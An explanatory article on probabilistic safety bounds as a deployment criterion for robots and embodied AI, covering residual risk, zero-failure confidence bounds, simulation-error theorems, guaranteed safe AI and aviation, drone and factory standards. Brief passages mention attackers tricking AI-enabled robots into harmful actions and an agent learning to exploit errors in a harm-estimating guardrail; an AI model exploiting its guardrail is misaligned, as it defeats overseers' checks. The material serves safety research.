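# Probabilistic safety bounds as a criterion for deploying robots and other embodied AI systems

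## What a probabilistic safety bound states

A probabilistic safety bound is a claim, made with a stated confidence, that a system's rate of dangerous failure under specified conditions is below a given number. For example, a hospital might want 95% confidence that a delivery robot runs into a person on fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips. Doctors have long reasoned this way about complications they have not yet seen, and engineers have done the same for the protection systems of nuclear reactors. Researchers now propose such bounds for embodied AI systems, which are physical machines controlled by learned models. A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

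Robotaxis carry passengers through city traffic, delivery drones fly parcels to private homes, and robot arms move parts within reach of factory workers. A software error in any of these machines can cause a collision. On November 20, 2026, an Amazon drone that had just made a delivery struck a fiber-optic cable and a garage in a Detroit suburb and became entangled in power lines, as Gil (2026) reported in *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes the 2018 death of a worker who had adjusted a sensor in a robotic cell, watched the robots complete two cycles without trouble, and stepped in during the third. That arm was a conventional industrial robot with no learned model, but a blow from an arm controlled by one would be just as dangerous.

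Failures like these are rare on any one trip or cycle but happen regularly across a large fleet. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. At that volume, a fault that occurs once in a million rides would occur once or twice a month. A team that made 10,000 test trips beforehand would have had about a 1% chance of seeing it. Factories worldwide use 5 million robots, according to the industry federation's count in The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026). If each robot hurt someone once in a thousand years of work, there would be 5,000 injuries a year. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, attributes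 rare failures to unusual combinations of starting conditions, sensor noise and surroundings. Ordinary testing can use most of its budget without encountering these combinations.

### Residual risk

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose to deploy such machines once someone has proved that their residual risk lies below a threshold, and they define that risk as an average. Let x be a scenario, one episode of operation such as a trip or a grasp. Let f(x) equal 1 if the scenario is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Then

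residual risk = E[f(x)], with x drawn from P(x; φ, π).

E is the expected value, and P is the distribution of scenarios, or how often each kind occurs. P depends on the behaviour of the machine, φ, and of its surroundings, π. Because f is always 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that a scenario drawn at random from P is unsafe. The safety claim is that this probability is below a threshold θ, written E[f(x)] < θ.

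Residual risk depends on the setting as well as the robot. Suppose a hospital robot makes 90% of its trips along quiet corridors, where it hits someone once in 100,000 trips, and 10% through a crowded lobby, where it hits someone once in 1,000. Its residual risk per trip is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 1 in 9,200. If the hospital starts sending half the trips through the lobby, the risk rises to about 1 in 2,000, even though the robot is the same.

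Some of that setting, unlike the weather, also reacts to the machine. For example, people may test whether a robot really stops for them. He and colleagues suggest treating such reactions as adversarial, within limits that law and domain knowledge make reasonable, so that the assessor computes the risk for a reasonable worst case instead of for typical behaviour.

### The parts of a complete claim

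A complete version of the hospital's claim might read: "Version 4 of the robot's software, in the ground-floor corridors during visiting hours, makes contact with a person on fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips, with 95% confidence." This specifies the system version, the operational domain (the places, conditions and tasks for which the claim holds), the failure counted, the threshold, the unit of exposure and the confidence level. If the hospital leaves any of these out, two people can test the claim honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

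The choice of which events count as failures can alone change the failure rate by orders of magnitude. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, and Hubbard notes that the state regulator counts any contact, however minor. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, uses about one fatality per 100 million miles as his reference for human drivers. The collision rate is 600 times higher, but the two rates can't be meaningfully compared because one includes scraped bumpers and the other counts only deaths.

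The operational domain also changes. Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. The area covered by its California filing grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 in 18, though Hubbard cautions that the tracts don't show where rides took place. A collision rate measured in the spring therefore comes from a somewhat different service than the one running in the autumn.

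Strigini offers a template for a safety claim, with blanks for the accident rate, the number of accident-free miles and the confidence level. He notes that the mathematics behind it assumes a stationary world, whereas manufacturers keep updating their software. It seems crazy to him to treat an upgraded car with a long accident-free record as a new vehicle with no experience, but he does not think its old miles count in full either. Their value as evidence depends on how confident the assessor can be that the upgrade was an improvement.

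### How the unit changes the claim

Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's California mileage rose by 18% while its rides fell by 3%, mostly because the cars drove more miles empty. Collisions fell by roughly 29% per ride and, calculated from the same counts, by about 41% per mile. A company could truthfully advertise either figure.

In the third quarter, the cars had 201 collisions in 4.08 million rides, or one per 20,300 rides. They drove 33.3 million miles, an average of 8.2 miles per ride, including empty driving. The table uses an assumed average speed of 20 miles an hour to convert miles to hours, and an assumed ten hours of driving a day to convert hours to years. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) gives the fleet sizes as 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and a planned 20,000 by the end of 2027.

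| Unit of exposure | Collisions | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One ride | 1 in 20,300 | none |
| One million miles | 6.0 | none |
| One hour of driving | 1 in 8,300 | 20 miles an hour on average |
| One car for a year | 0.44 | ten hours of driving a day |
| 4,000 cars for a year | about 1,760 | California's rate holds in every city |
| 20,000 cars for a year | about 8,800 | the rate stays the same as the fleet grows |

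Every row describes the same driving. This service would meet a limit of "fewer than 1 collision in 10,000" if the unit were rides, but not if it were hours. The rows for whole fleets matter most to the public, because the number of people hurt can grow fivefold while the rate per mile stays the same.

The thresholds that He and colleagues quote are hard to compare across machines because their units differ. The thresholds are 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft, 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects, and 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population" for self-driving cars. A robot arm that moved 600 items an hour and failed at exactly the threshold rate would fail about every 17 hours. The figure for cars doesn't specify an amount of driving, so converting it into a rate per mile requires deciding how many miles it covers and over what period.

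### From a clean record to an upper bound

Waymo's 6.0 collisions per million miles is a measured average, the number of past collisions divided by the miles driven. For a machine that has not yet failed, this average is zero, but few people would believe that its true failure rate is zero. A safety claim therefore requires an upper confidence bound, which is a number computed from the data by a method whose result exceeds the true failure rate in a stated share of repeated tests.

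When there have been no failures the calculation is short. Suppose that every trip has the same probability p of failure and that trips do not influence one another. The probability of n safe trips in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable stroke of luck, so the tester picks a small probability α and rules out every p for which

(1 − p)^n ≤ α.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p), where the inequality reverses because ln(1 − p) is negative. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln α is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so showing that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. Conversely, n trials without a failure give an upper bound of 1 − α^(1/n) on the failure rate, which is close to 3/n at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this exact formula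 for small medical trials.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the short form, when n exceeds 30, to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in their own series of operations.

If a delivery robot completes 3,000 trips without a failure, the exact 95% upper bound on its failure probability per trip is 0.000998, or about 1 in 1,000. Establishing a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes at least 2,995 failure-free trips at 95% confidence and 4,603 at 99%. A single failure among the 3,000 trips would have raised the 95% bound to about 1 in 630. The rates that matter on roads require far more testing, since a bound of 1 in a million needs about three million failure-free trips.

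The 95% describes the test. If a hundred manufacturers each submitted a robot whose true failure rate was exactly 1 in 1,000, about five of the robots would complete 3,000 trips without a failure by luck. The test would also reject many safer robots. A robot three times safer, with a true rate of 1 in 3,000, would pass only 37% of the time.

### The probability that the rate is low enough

What a hospital manager would probably like to hear is how likely it is that this particular robot's rate is below 1 in 1,000. The upper confidence bound does not answer that, because it treats the rate as fixed and only the test results as random. A Bayesian analysis does answer it, but it requires a prior, a distribution that expresses what the assessor believed about the rate before the test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, write the answer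 after n successes as

P(X ≤ b | n successes) = E[(1 − X)^n · 1(X ≤ b)] / E[(1 − X)^n],

where X is the unknown failure rate, b is the required bound, and 1(X ≤ b) equals 1 when the rate meets the bound and 0 otherwise. In words, each candidate rate gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the clean run, and the answer is the share of the weight that ends up at or below b.

For the robot's 3,000 trips, a prior that treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely gives a 95.0% probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. That agreement with the confidence bound is a coincidence of this prior. Another standard "neutral" choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 98.6%. An assessor who began by putting nine chances in ten on a rate just above 1 in 1,000, and one in ten on a rate of 1 in 10,000, would end at only 62%. (Conservative Bayesian inference, the method Salako and Zhao extend,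 reports the least favourable answer among all the priors an assessor cannot rule out.)

The spread is so wide because a record without failures provides little evidence to correct a prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a drug given to 167 patients, none of whom had a serious reaction. The 95% upper confidence bound on the reaction rate is 1.8%. They then use a prior centred on the known risk of an older drug, 0.15%, with 95% of its weight below 0.75%. This gives a 95% posterior probability that the rate is below 0.11%, a limit about sixteen times lower than the confidence bound. They prefer the Bayesian answer and urge analysts to be candid about everything they know instead of making the inputs deliberately cautious. That is good advice for a doctor choosing between two drugs, but it is less comfortable when the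 seller of a robot also supplies the prior. A regulator then has some reason to ask for the cruder confidence bound as well.

### Independence and unchanged conditions

Everything above depends on the two assumptions in the derivation. Assuming that every run has the same probability of failure is simple, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes, but embodied AI systems can violate this assumption in several ways.

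Trials are independent when the result of one doesn't change the probability that the next will fail. As an example of dependent trials, Salako and Zhao describe a self-driving car that makes a series of mistakes after driving conditions suddenly change. A failure can also corrupt software's internal state, making another failure more likely. They model this dependence with a second unknown, λ, the probability that a trial fails if the previous one did. When λ exceeds the overall failure rate, failures come in bursts.

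When failures come in bursts, a test can have far fewer independent trials than trips. Suppose the robot made its 3,000 trips over 30 days, 100 a day, and each day's light and crowds determined whether all of that day's trips went well or all went badly. The tester would then have 30 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Real dependence is rarely so complete, so the correct bound would lie somewhere between the two, but the tester cannot work out where from the trip count alone.

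In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor starts out 75% confident that a system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000, but also thinks test results may be positively correlated. As tests without failures accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 rises and then falls. A very long record without failures could come from a safe system, but it could also come from tests that were all too easy or a monitor that missed failures. The decline does not occur if the system is simple enough that it might have no faults. Salako and Zhao do not think anyone can expect that of self-driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning.

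Conditions are unchanged if the machine stays the same and its trips during and after the test come from the same mix of situations. Salako and Zhao call that mix the operational profile, and require testers to draw each test case with the probability it has in real use. A bound based on three thousand trips through quiet corridors therefore doesn't apply to trips through the lobby. A repair also counts as a change. If a reactor protection system fails during the test, engineers take it offline, fix it and start again with a new sequence of demands.

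The worker who died in 2018 had watched the robot complete two cycles without a failure. By the zero-failure rule, two such trials leave an upper bound of 78% on the probability of failure, so they provide almost no evidence of safety. Even a bound from two thousand such trials would not have applied to the third cycle, because the worker had watched the first two from outside the robot's pod and was inside it for the third.

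## The argument for deploying on a proven bound

Developers usually judge whether a robot is ready by empirical evaluation, running many tests and fixing the failures they find. He and colleagues object that this gives no guarantee about the failures the tests missed. Deterministic proof, the older ideal, establishes that a machine is safe in every scenario, but it is impractical for a large neural network on a busy street. Verification time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, complicated surroundings multiply the states to check, and the simplifications that make a proof feasible can make the machine too cautious to be useful. He and colleagues therefore propose provable probabilistic safety, in which the developer proves that residual risk is below a threshold θ, deploys the machine, and then makes it safer and proves a lower threshold.

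Deploying on a proven bound is more like testing than it sounds. The hospital robot's 3,000 failure-free trips were an empirical test, and they gave an upper bound on its failure rate with 95% confidence, provided that the trips were independent and conditions did not change. He and colleagues add a way to combine such a test with formal proof, and they list the errors that simulating the trips introduces.

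### Making the machine safer between proofs

Under the zero-failure rule, each tenfold reduction in θ requires ten times as many failure-free trips, so later rounds of the loop require the most testing. The machine must also improve. He and colleagues look for improvements at three levels and compare each to a way societies manage people. Developers can build safe behaviour into the AI model, much as education shapes character, for example by adding a layer that corrects any output that breaks a constraint. They can add controllers that physically prevent dangerous movements. They can also find the remaining failures and train the machine on them, which He and colleagues compare to punishing crimes.

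Training on failures is difficult when they are rare. He and colleagues note that these machines often need failure rates below 1 in a million, whereas earlier research on learning from rare cases usually dealt with rates above 1 in 1,000. They propose concentrating training on critical moments, for instance by using a generative model to produce more dangerous scenarios.

### Combining a proof with a test

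The proposed proof divides scenarios into a region Ω, where formal methods can establish safety, and everything else. It then requires

f(x) = 0 for every x in Ω, and E[f(x)] < θ when only scenarios outside Ω count.

For the hospital robot, Ω might contain slow trips along corridors, where engineers can prove that the controller always stops in time. Testers would use statistics to assess trips through the crowded lobby. He and his colleagues hope that Ω will eventually cover most normal scenarios and leave only a few unusual ones.

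Such a proof holds only while its assumptions do. If it assumes a dry floor, a trip down a freshly mopped corridor lies outside Ω. He and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the modelled and the real system often break formal guarantees, and they assign the resulting failures to the statistical part. That is logically sound, but the testers then need to know how often the assumptions fail, including those nobody thought to write down.

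### Theorem 1: the errors between a simulation and a real robot

Testers would do most of the statistical work in simulation, so He and colleagues need a route from a simulated failure rate to a real one. Their route takes one step at a time. Consider four failure rates, all counting only failures outside Ω:

- R, for the real machine in its real surroundings
- A, for the real machine in simulated surroundings
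- B, for the simulated machine in simulated surroundings
- m, the rate that testers measure in n simulated scenarios

Adding and subtracting the intermediate rates gives

R = m + (B − m) + (A − B) + (R − A).

No difference can exceed its own absolute value, so

R ≤ m + |B − m| + |A − B| + |R − A|.

The three absolute values are the sampling error, the system-model error and the environment-model error. By Theorem 1, if the right-hand side is below θ, the real failure rate is also below θ.

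The inequality is the triangle inequality, which is true of any four numbers, so it holds however good or bad the simulator is. How useful it is depends entirely on how tightly someone can bound the three errors. The table shows an invented case in which the hospital wants fewer than 100 collisions per 100,000 trips and the simulator has produced 20 in 100,000. The sampling error is a 95% bound, and the two model errors are assumptions.

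| Term | Collisions per 100,000 trips | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 20 | a safer robot |
| Sampling error | 9 | more simulated trips |
| System-model error | 30 | a more accurate model of the robot |
| Environment-model error | 60 | a more accurate model of the visitors |
| Upper limit on the real rate | 119 | |

The robot does not qualify, even though its simulated collision rate is a fifth of the threshold. Ten million simulated trips would reduce the sampling error to less than 1, but the total would still be about 111. The theorem also adds the model errors to the total even when the simulator overstates the danger, as it would if the simulated visitors were more reckless than real ones.

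Limiting the model errors is the hard part, because together they cover the gap between the real and simulated collision rates. Measuring that gap by counting real collisions requires a bound on the real collision rate, which is what the hospital wanted in the first place. He and colleagues call real-world assessment the ideal way to measure the machine's share of the gap, but concede that it scales poorly. A general measure of realism is of limited help, because a simulator could give every possible group of scenarios the right probability to within 0.1 percentage points and still miss collisions that happen on 1 trip in 1,000.

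For the surroundings, He and colleagues suggest a more promising method, which estimates how many times more often a scenario occurs in reality than in the simulator. If no type of collision were more than four times as common in reality, a simulated rate of 20 would imply a real rate of at most 80. But this ratio has no upper limit for types of collision that the simulator never produces, which are the ones safety engineers worry about most.

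### Theorem 2: what removing the proved region achieves

According to Theorem 2, splitting off Ω reduces the overall error. Suppose the hospital proves that the robot never hits anyone in the corridors, where it makes 90% of its trips. All 20 simulated collisions must then have happened in the lobby, so the testers can run all 100,000 simulated trips there. They would expect about 200 collisions instead of 20. After they multiply the lobby's collision rate by its 10% share of trips, the sampling error falls from 9 to about 2.8 per 100,000 trips. In general, if a share 1/α of scenarios lies outside Ω, sampling only from those scenarios reduces the error about as much as taking α times as many samples from all scenarios.

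The model errors do not change. Corridor trips contributed no collisions to either the real or the simulated rate, so removing them does not reduce the gap between the two. The proof by He and colleagues shows that both terms stay equal. The upper limit in the table would fall from 119 to about 113, and the robot would still not qualify.

The proof's claim that the sampling error is strictly smaller after the split is also too strong, because it holds on average but not for every sample. If the simulated rate is 20 per 100,000, a test across the whole hospital might produce exactly 20 collisions and have no error. A lobby-only test might produce 210 collisions instead of 200, an error of 1 per 100,000 trips once weighted. The larger weakness is the proof's assumption that scenarios outside Ω make up about the same share in simulation as in reality. If the hospital moves trips from the corridors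 to the lobby, the overall collision rate rises even though the proof about corridors remains valid.

### Proving the bound again after each update

Because a software update can greatly change the machine's behaviour, He and colleagues require a new proof after each one. They hope that importance sampling, which tests dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference, will make the proofs fast enough to keep up with releases. To their knowledge, nobody has yet implemented an effective solution for updates. They expect most of the machine's surroundings to stay stable for long periods, so developers could update that part of the simulator infrequently.

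This is stricter than Strigini's position that an upgraded car's old miles still provide some evidence. Testing each version separately also gives a company more chances to pass by luck. If 20 successive versions all have a failure rate exactly at the threshold, and each faces an independent test at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A company that keeps revising its software until a version passes therefore needs stricter tests than a company that tests once.

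### Is the method more objective than expert judgement?

Engineers already use quantitative risk assessment to estimate how likely rare accidents are. They list the events that could start an accident, draw logic diagrams of how each could lead to a system failure, and estimate the probabilities from experience and expert judgement. He et al. criticise this as unreliable because the results can vary with the expert and the method. They want an objective target, such as the crash rate of self-driving cars, and an objective method, sampling from a simulator that reproduces the real distribution of scenarios.

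The criticism still applies in part to their method. Someone must decide which contacts count as crashes, how badly a pedestrian might reasonably behave, which assumptions hold inside Ω and how large the model errors could be. Two competent teams could make different choices and prove different thresholds for the same robot. He and colleagues also say that their method ensures consistency with the real world, but that is true only if the model errors are small, and they describe calculating those errors as challenging. With their method, though, two teams who agree on a simulator and a definition of failure will get results that differ only by chance, whereas two experts who agree on a logic diagram can still disagree about every probability in it.

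### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of safety-critical AI should provide quantitative safety guarantees. In its proposed design, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be absolute or a proven upper limit on the probability of failure.

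For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues would write the specification as a set of prioritized rules. The world model would cover other road users, weather and the car's own components. While the car was driving, monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still held, and a backup system would take over if they did not, because nobody can safely switch off a moving car's controller. Their household robot example is much less developed. Its specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans" but does not define harm in a form that a verifier could check.

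Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing can provide some quantitative evidence. In their example, a car that drives a million miles without intervention probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. The zero-failure formula gives 63% confidence in that bound, not 95%. Their main worry is that conditions will change, for example because human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. They cite bridges as a precedent for relying on theory. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering knowledge later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Bridge builders had an easier problem, though, because steel doesn't adapt to bridges the way drivers may adapt to self-driving cars.

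The two proposals differ most in the kind of model they rely on. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide, from level 0 (no model) to level 5 (a specification that holds in every possible world). A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. By contrast, He and colleagues want data-driven simulators built with generative AI, which are closest to level 1. Their reason is that an explicit model of a complicated environment either leaves out unusual cases or covers them so conservatively that the proven θ is too high to be useful. A regulator may therefore have to choose between a loose bound from a model that outsiders can inspect and a tighter bound from one that they can't.

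Dalrymple and colleagues also show how an imperfect world model weakens a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. With ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety over that hour is 96.5%. Meeting the aircraft threshold of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require ε below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

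### From the component to the whole machine

The quantity in He and colleagues' work also has a predecessor in software engineering. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) take all the inputs that a neural network gets wrong and add up their probabilities of occurring in use. This sum has the same form as residual risk, but it counts wrong outputs rather than injuries. A network that misidentifies a pedestrian in one video frame may identify them correctly in the next, long before the car would need to brake.

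Failures of learned models are too easy to find for engineers to argue that a model may contain no faults, as they sometimes do for simple conventional software. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not deliver provable guarantees for systems with learned components. They propose analysing the whole system as well as its learned components, and developing formal methods that carry statistical guarantees from the components up to the system. The average that He and colleagues take over complete scenarios avoids the need to carry guarantees upward, because it measures what the whole machine does. However, every change to a component calls the whole result into question.

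### Bounding the harm from a single action

An average over all trips doesn't show whether the robot's next movement is dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes calculating an upper bound on the probability of harm before each action and blocking the action if the bound is too high. The paper compares the method to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct. Nobody knows which, so the safe course is to exclude members whose theories the data have made implausible, then listen to the remaining member who predicts the most harm.

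The method ranks theories by their posterior probability, which is their plausibility given the data. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at all times. The highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts is then at least as high as the true probability. Unlike the zero-failure rule, this result does not require independent observations or unchanging conditions.

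The bound requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior probability above zero. This requirement raises the same difficulty as environment-model error. For a robot among people, no list of theories is likely to include one that is exactly true, and the closest may still be wrong about harm.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a toy problem in which an agent chose repeatedly among ten options and the episode ended in an explosion if a reward was too large. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee would need α below about 1 in 20,000, which keeps even very implausible theories in the set. Over 10,000 episodes, guardrails with α close to 0 blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. Guardrails with α close to 1 blocked few actions, and the agent died often. At values in between, the method did about as well as averaging the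 theories' predictions.

Small risks also add up over many decisions. In the experiment, an agent that took a 10% risk of dying at each of 25 steps would have a 93% chance of dying. If the hospital robot makes 1,000 decisions per trip, its guardrail would have to limit the risk of each decision to 1 in a million to keep the risk for the whole trip below 1 in 1,000.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio calls ordinary safety tests spot checks and sees an advantage in an approach whose estimates improve with more computing power, without requiring unlimited data. The open problems he lists include excessive caution and errors that the agent might learn to exploit in the neural network estimating the probabilities. Such a guardrail could lower a robot's residual risk, but someone would still have to measure that risk.

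### Can a model of the world be good enough?

The sharpest published criticism concerns guaranteed safe AI and predates He and colleagues' paper. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because its supporters must still show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had guaranteed that its onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but nobody had proved that the craft would land or that a short circuit would not stop the software.

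*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the 2024 paper, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact value. If the model allows for everything the real system might do, and more, a proof of safety in the model also holds for the real system. The reply also describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players.

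The temperature example answers the objection in principle, but only where someone can establish the limits, which is plausible for a motor but much less so for a toddler. The table-tennis robot is weaker evidence because, by the reply's own account, its approximation has no certified error limit. In terms of Theorem 1, the system-model error was small enough for the robot to win games, but nobody knew how small. Under the reply's proposal, a monitor would detect deviations and switch to a backup controller. This is good engineering, but it works only if the monitor detects the deviation before the robot hurts someone.

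Part of this criticism applies less to the proposal by He and colleagues. Dickson mainly objects to claims of zero failures and would find rough estimates of failure rates "much more reasonable". Provable probabilistic safety allows for failures, and Theorem 1 includes the mismatch between model and reality as an explicit term in the bound. Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies, because someone has to assign a value to that term.

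### Risks that an average leaves out

Later work on embodied AI raises further difficulties but does not directly answer He and colleagues. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey published a year after their proposal, still includes the research question of which kinds of formal, statistical, empirical and operational evidence can support a limited claim about deployment.

Deliberate attacks are one difficulty. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, warn that people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions and call for several layers of context-aware safeguards. *From bits to atoms* (2026), another survey, examines how attacks and faults spread through a system until they cause physical harm. Residual risk weights each scenario by how often it occurs, but an attacker looks for the scenarios that fail. An instruction that makes a robot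 strike someone might almost never occur in normal use but become common soon after somebody publishes it. The reasonable worst case of He and colleagues covers visitors who step in front of a robot to see if it stops, but hardly covers someone trying to turn it into a weapon.

The forum post *Open questions in physical AI safety* also points out that robots sharing the same model weights can fail in the same way at the same moment. Suppose 10,000 robots each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone on a given day. If they fail independently, about one person is hurt each day. If they all fail together, 10,000 people are hurt in a single day, once every 27 years on average. The residual risk is the same in both cases, but a hospital could cope only with the first.

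The average also doesn't show who is at risk. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that whether a residual risk is justified depends partly on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress. In the earlier example, the hospital robot hit someone on 1 in 9,200 trips overall but on 1 in 1,000 trips through the lobby. A bound of 1 in 5,000 would hold for the hospital as a whole, but on trips past visitors in the lobby the robot would hit someone five times as often as the bound allows.

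## Numerical safety targets in law, certification and standards

A developer who follows He and colleagues needs a value for θ and would naturally look for one in the rules that already govern dangerous machines. Aviation guidance, for example, allows one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and a European regulation on driverless vehicles mentions one death per ten million hours. But these figures are rates of different things, and in most regimes an applicant can get approval without measuring how often the software fails.

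### How aviation arrived at 10⁻⁹

The billion-hour figure goes back to Concorde. According to the history in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these. Checking every hazard against the resulting total of 10⁻⁷ per hour proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

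10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The limit therefore applies to one failure condition, such as losing all flight controls, not to the whole aircraft. He and colleagues quote 10⁻⁹ as the threshold for aircraft, but their residual risk covers every kind of failure. The comparable aviation figure is 10⁻⁷ for all systems together, a hundred times higher. Suppose all the aircraft of one type fly a lifetime total of 300 million hours and have 100 failure conditions, each exactly at the limit. Each condition would have a 26% chance of occurring at least once, but the fleet would have 30 catastrophic accidents on average.

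The FAA allows less severe failures to happen more often. Its limit is about 10⁻⁷ per hour for hazardous failures, which could seriously injure or kill a few people, and about 10⁻⁵ per hour for major ones, which might cause injuries. For the two most severe categories, the FAA is willing to accept a result up to three times the limit.

Meeting a numerical target is not enough for approval. The binding US aviation rule requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets as 10⁻⁹ in its non-binding guidance. The rule also forbids designs in which a single failure causes a catastrophe, and the FAA won't accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience shows that the failure can happen. For a machine steered by one neural network, the ban on single failures could be harder to meet than the numerical target, because one wrong output could cause a crash.

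The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to extend the 10⁻⁹ target to electric vertical take-off aircraft (air taxis) that carry passengers over congested areas.

### Why aviation does not measure software failures

Engineers can measure on a test bench how fast a hydraulic pump wears out, but a software error is a design mistake, present from the first flight, that causes problems whenever certain inputs trigger it. Engineers could once find such mistakes by testing a simple system exhaustively. The FAA concedes that exhaustive testing of complex systems is either impossible, because nobody can determine all their states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Directly demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about three billion failure-free hours.

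Manufacturers use development assurance for software instead of estimating its failure rate. They write down what the software must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the finished system meets them. The more dangerous a malfunction would be, the more rigorous this work has to be. DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, has five levels, and the strictest covers software whose failure could be catastrophic. A level describes how carefully a team worked and does not correspond to a failure rate. The committee behind the standard gave no credit for statistical predictions of software reliability because it had no confidence in them.

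This approach is difficult to apply to a learned model. An engineer can trace a line of conventional code to the requirement it implements, but cannot do the same for one of the millions of weights in a neural network. Committees at SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write aviation standards, have been drafting a separate process for machine learning. Aviation is therefore a weaker precedent for provable probabilistic safety than its well-known numerical target suggests. Regulators accept a calculated probability for hardware but chose a different method for software, which is what He and colleagues want to cover.

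### Drones and the people below them

Small drones seldom go through airliner-style certification. For riskier flights, European operators can use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method written by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. Its target for people on the ground is at most one death per million flight hours. In simplified form,

deaths per hour = losses of control per hour × people in the crash area × chance that each one dies.

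Suppose a drone crash would kill everyone in an area of 100 square metres. Over a city district with 10,000 people per square kilometre, that area contains one person on average, so the drone may go out of control at most once in a million hours. Over farmland with 100 people per square kilometre, the limit is once in 10,000 hours. Like residual risk, this calculation ties the permitted failure rate to the place where the machine operates.

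SORA does not require operators to demonstrate the resulting rate by flying. It assigns each operation one of six assurance levels, based on the risk to people below and to other aircraft. Each level has safety objectives for areas such as maintenance, crew training and design. For less risky flights, the operator's own declaration that it meets an objective is often enough, while the riskiest flights require outside verification. An aviation authority then decides whether to authorise the flights.

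### Factory robots

In factories, numerical targets apply to the equipment that stops a robot, such as an emergency stop button or a light curtain that halts the arm when someone breaks its beam. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, groups these safety functions into safety integrity levels (SIL). ISO 13849-1, a standard for machinery, uses performance levels from a to e. The table gives the bands for functions in frequent or continuous use.

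| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | no level | a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | d |
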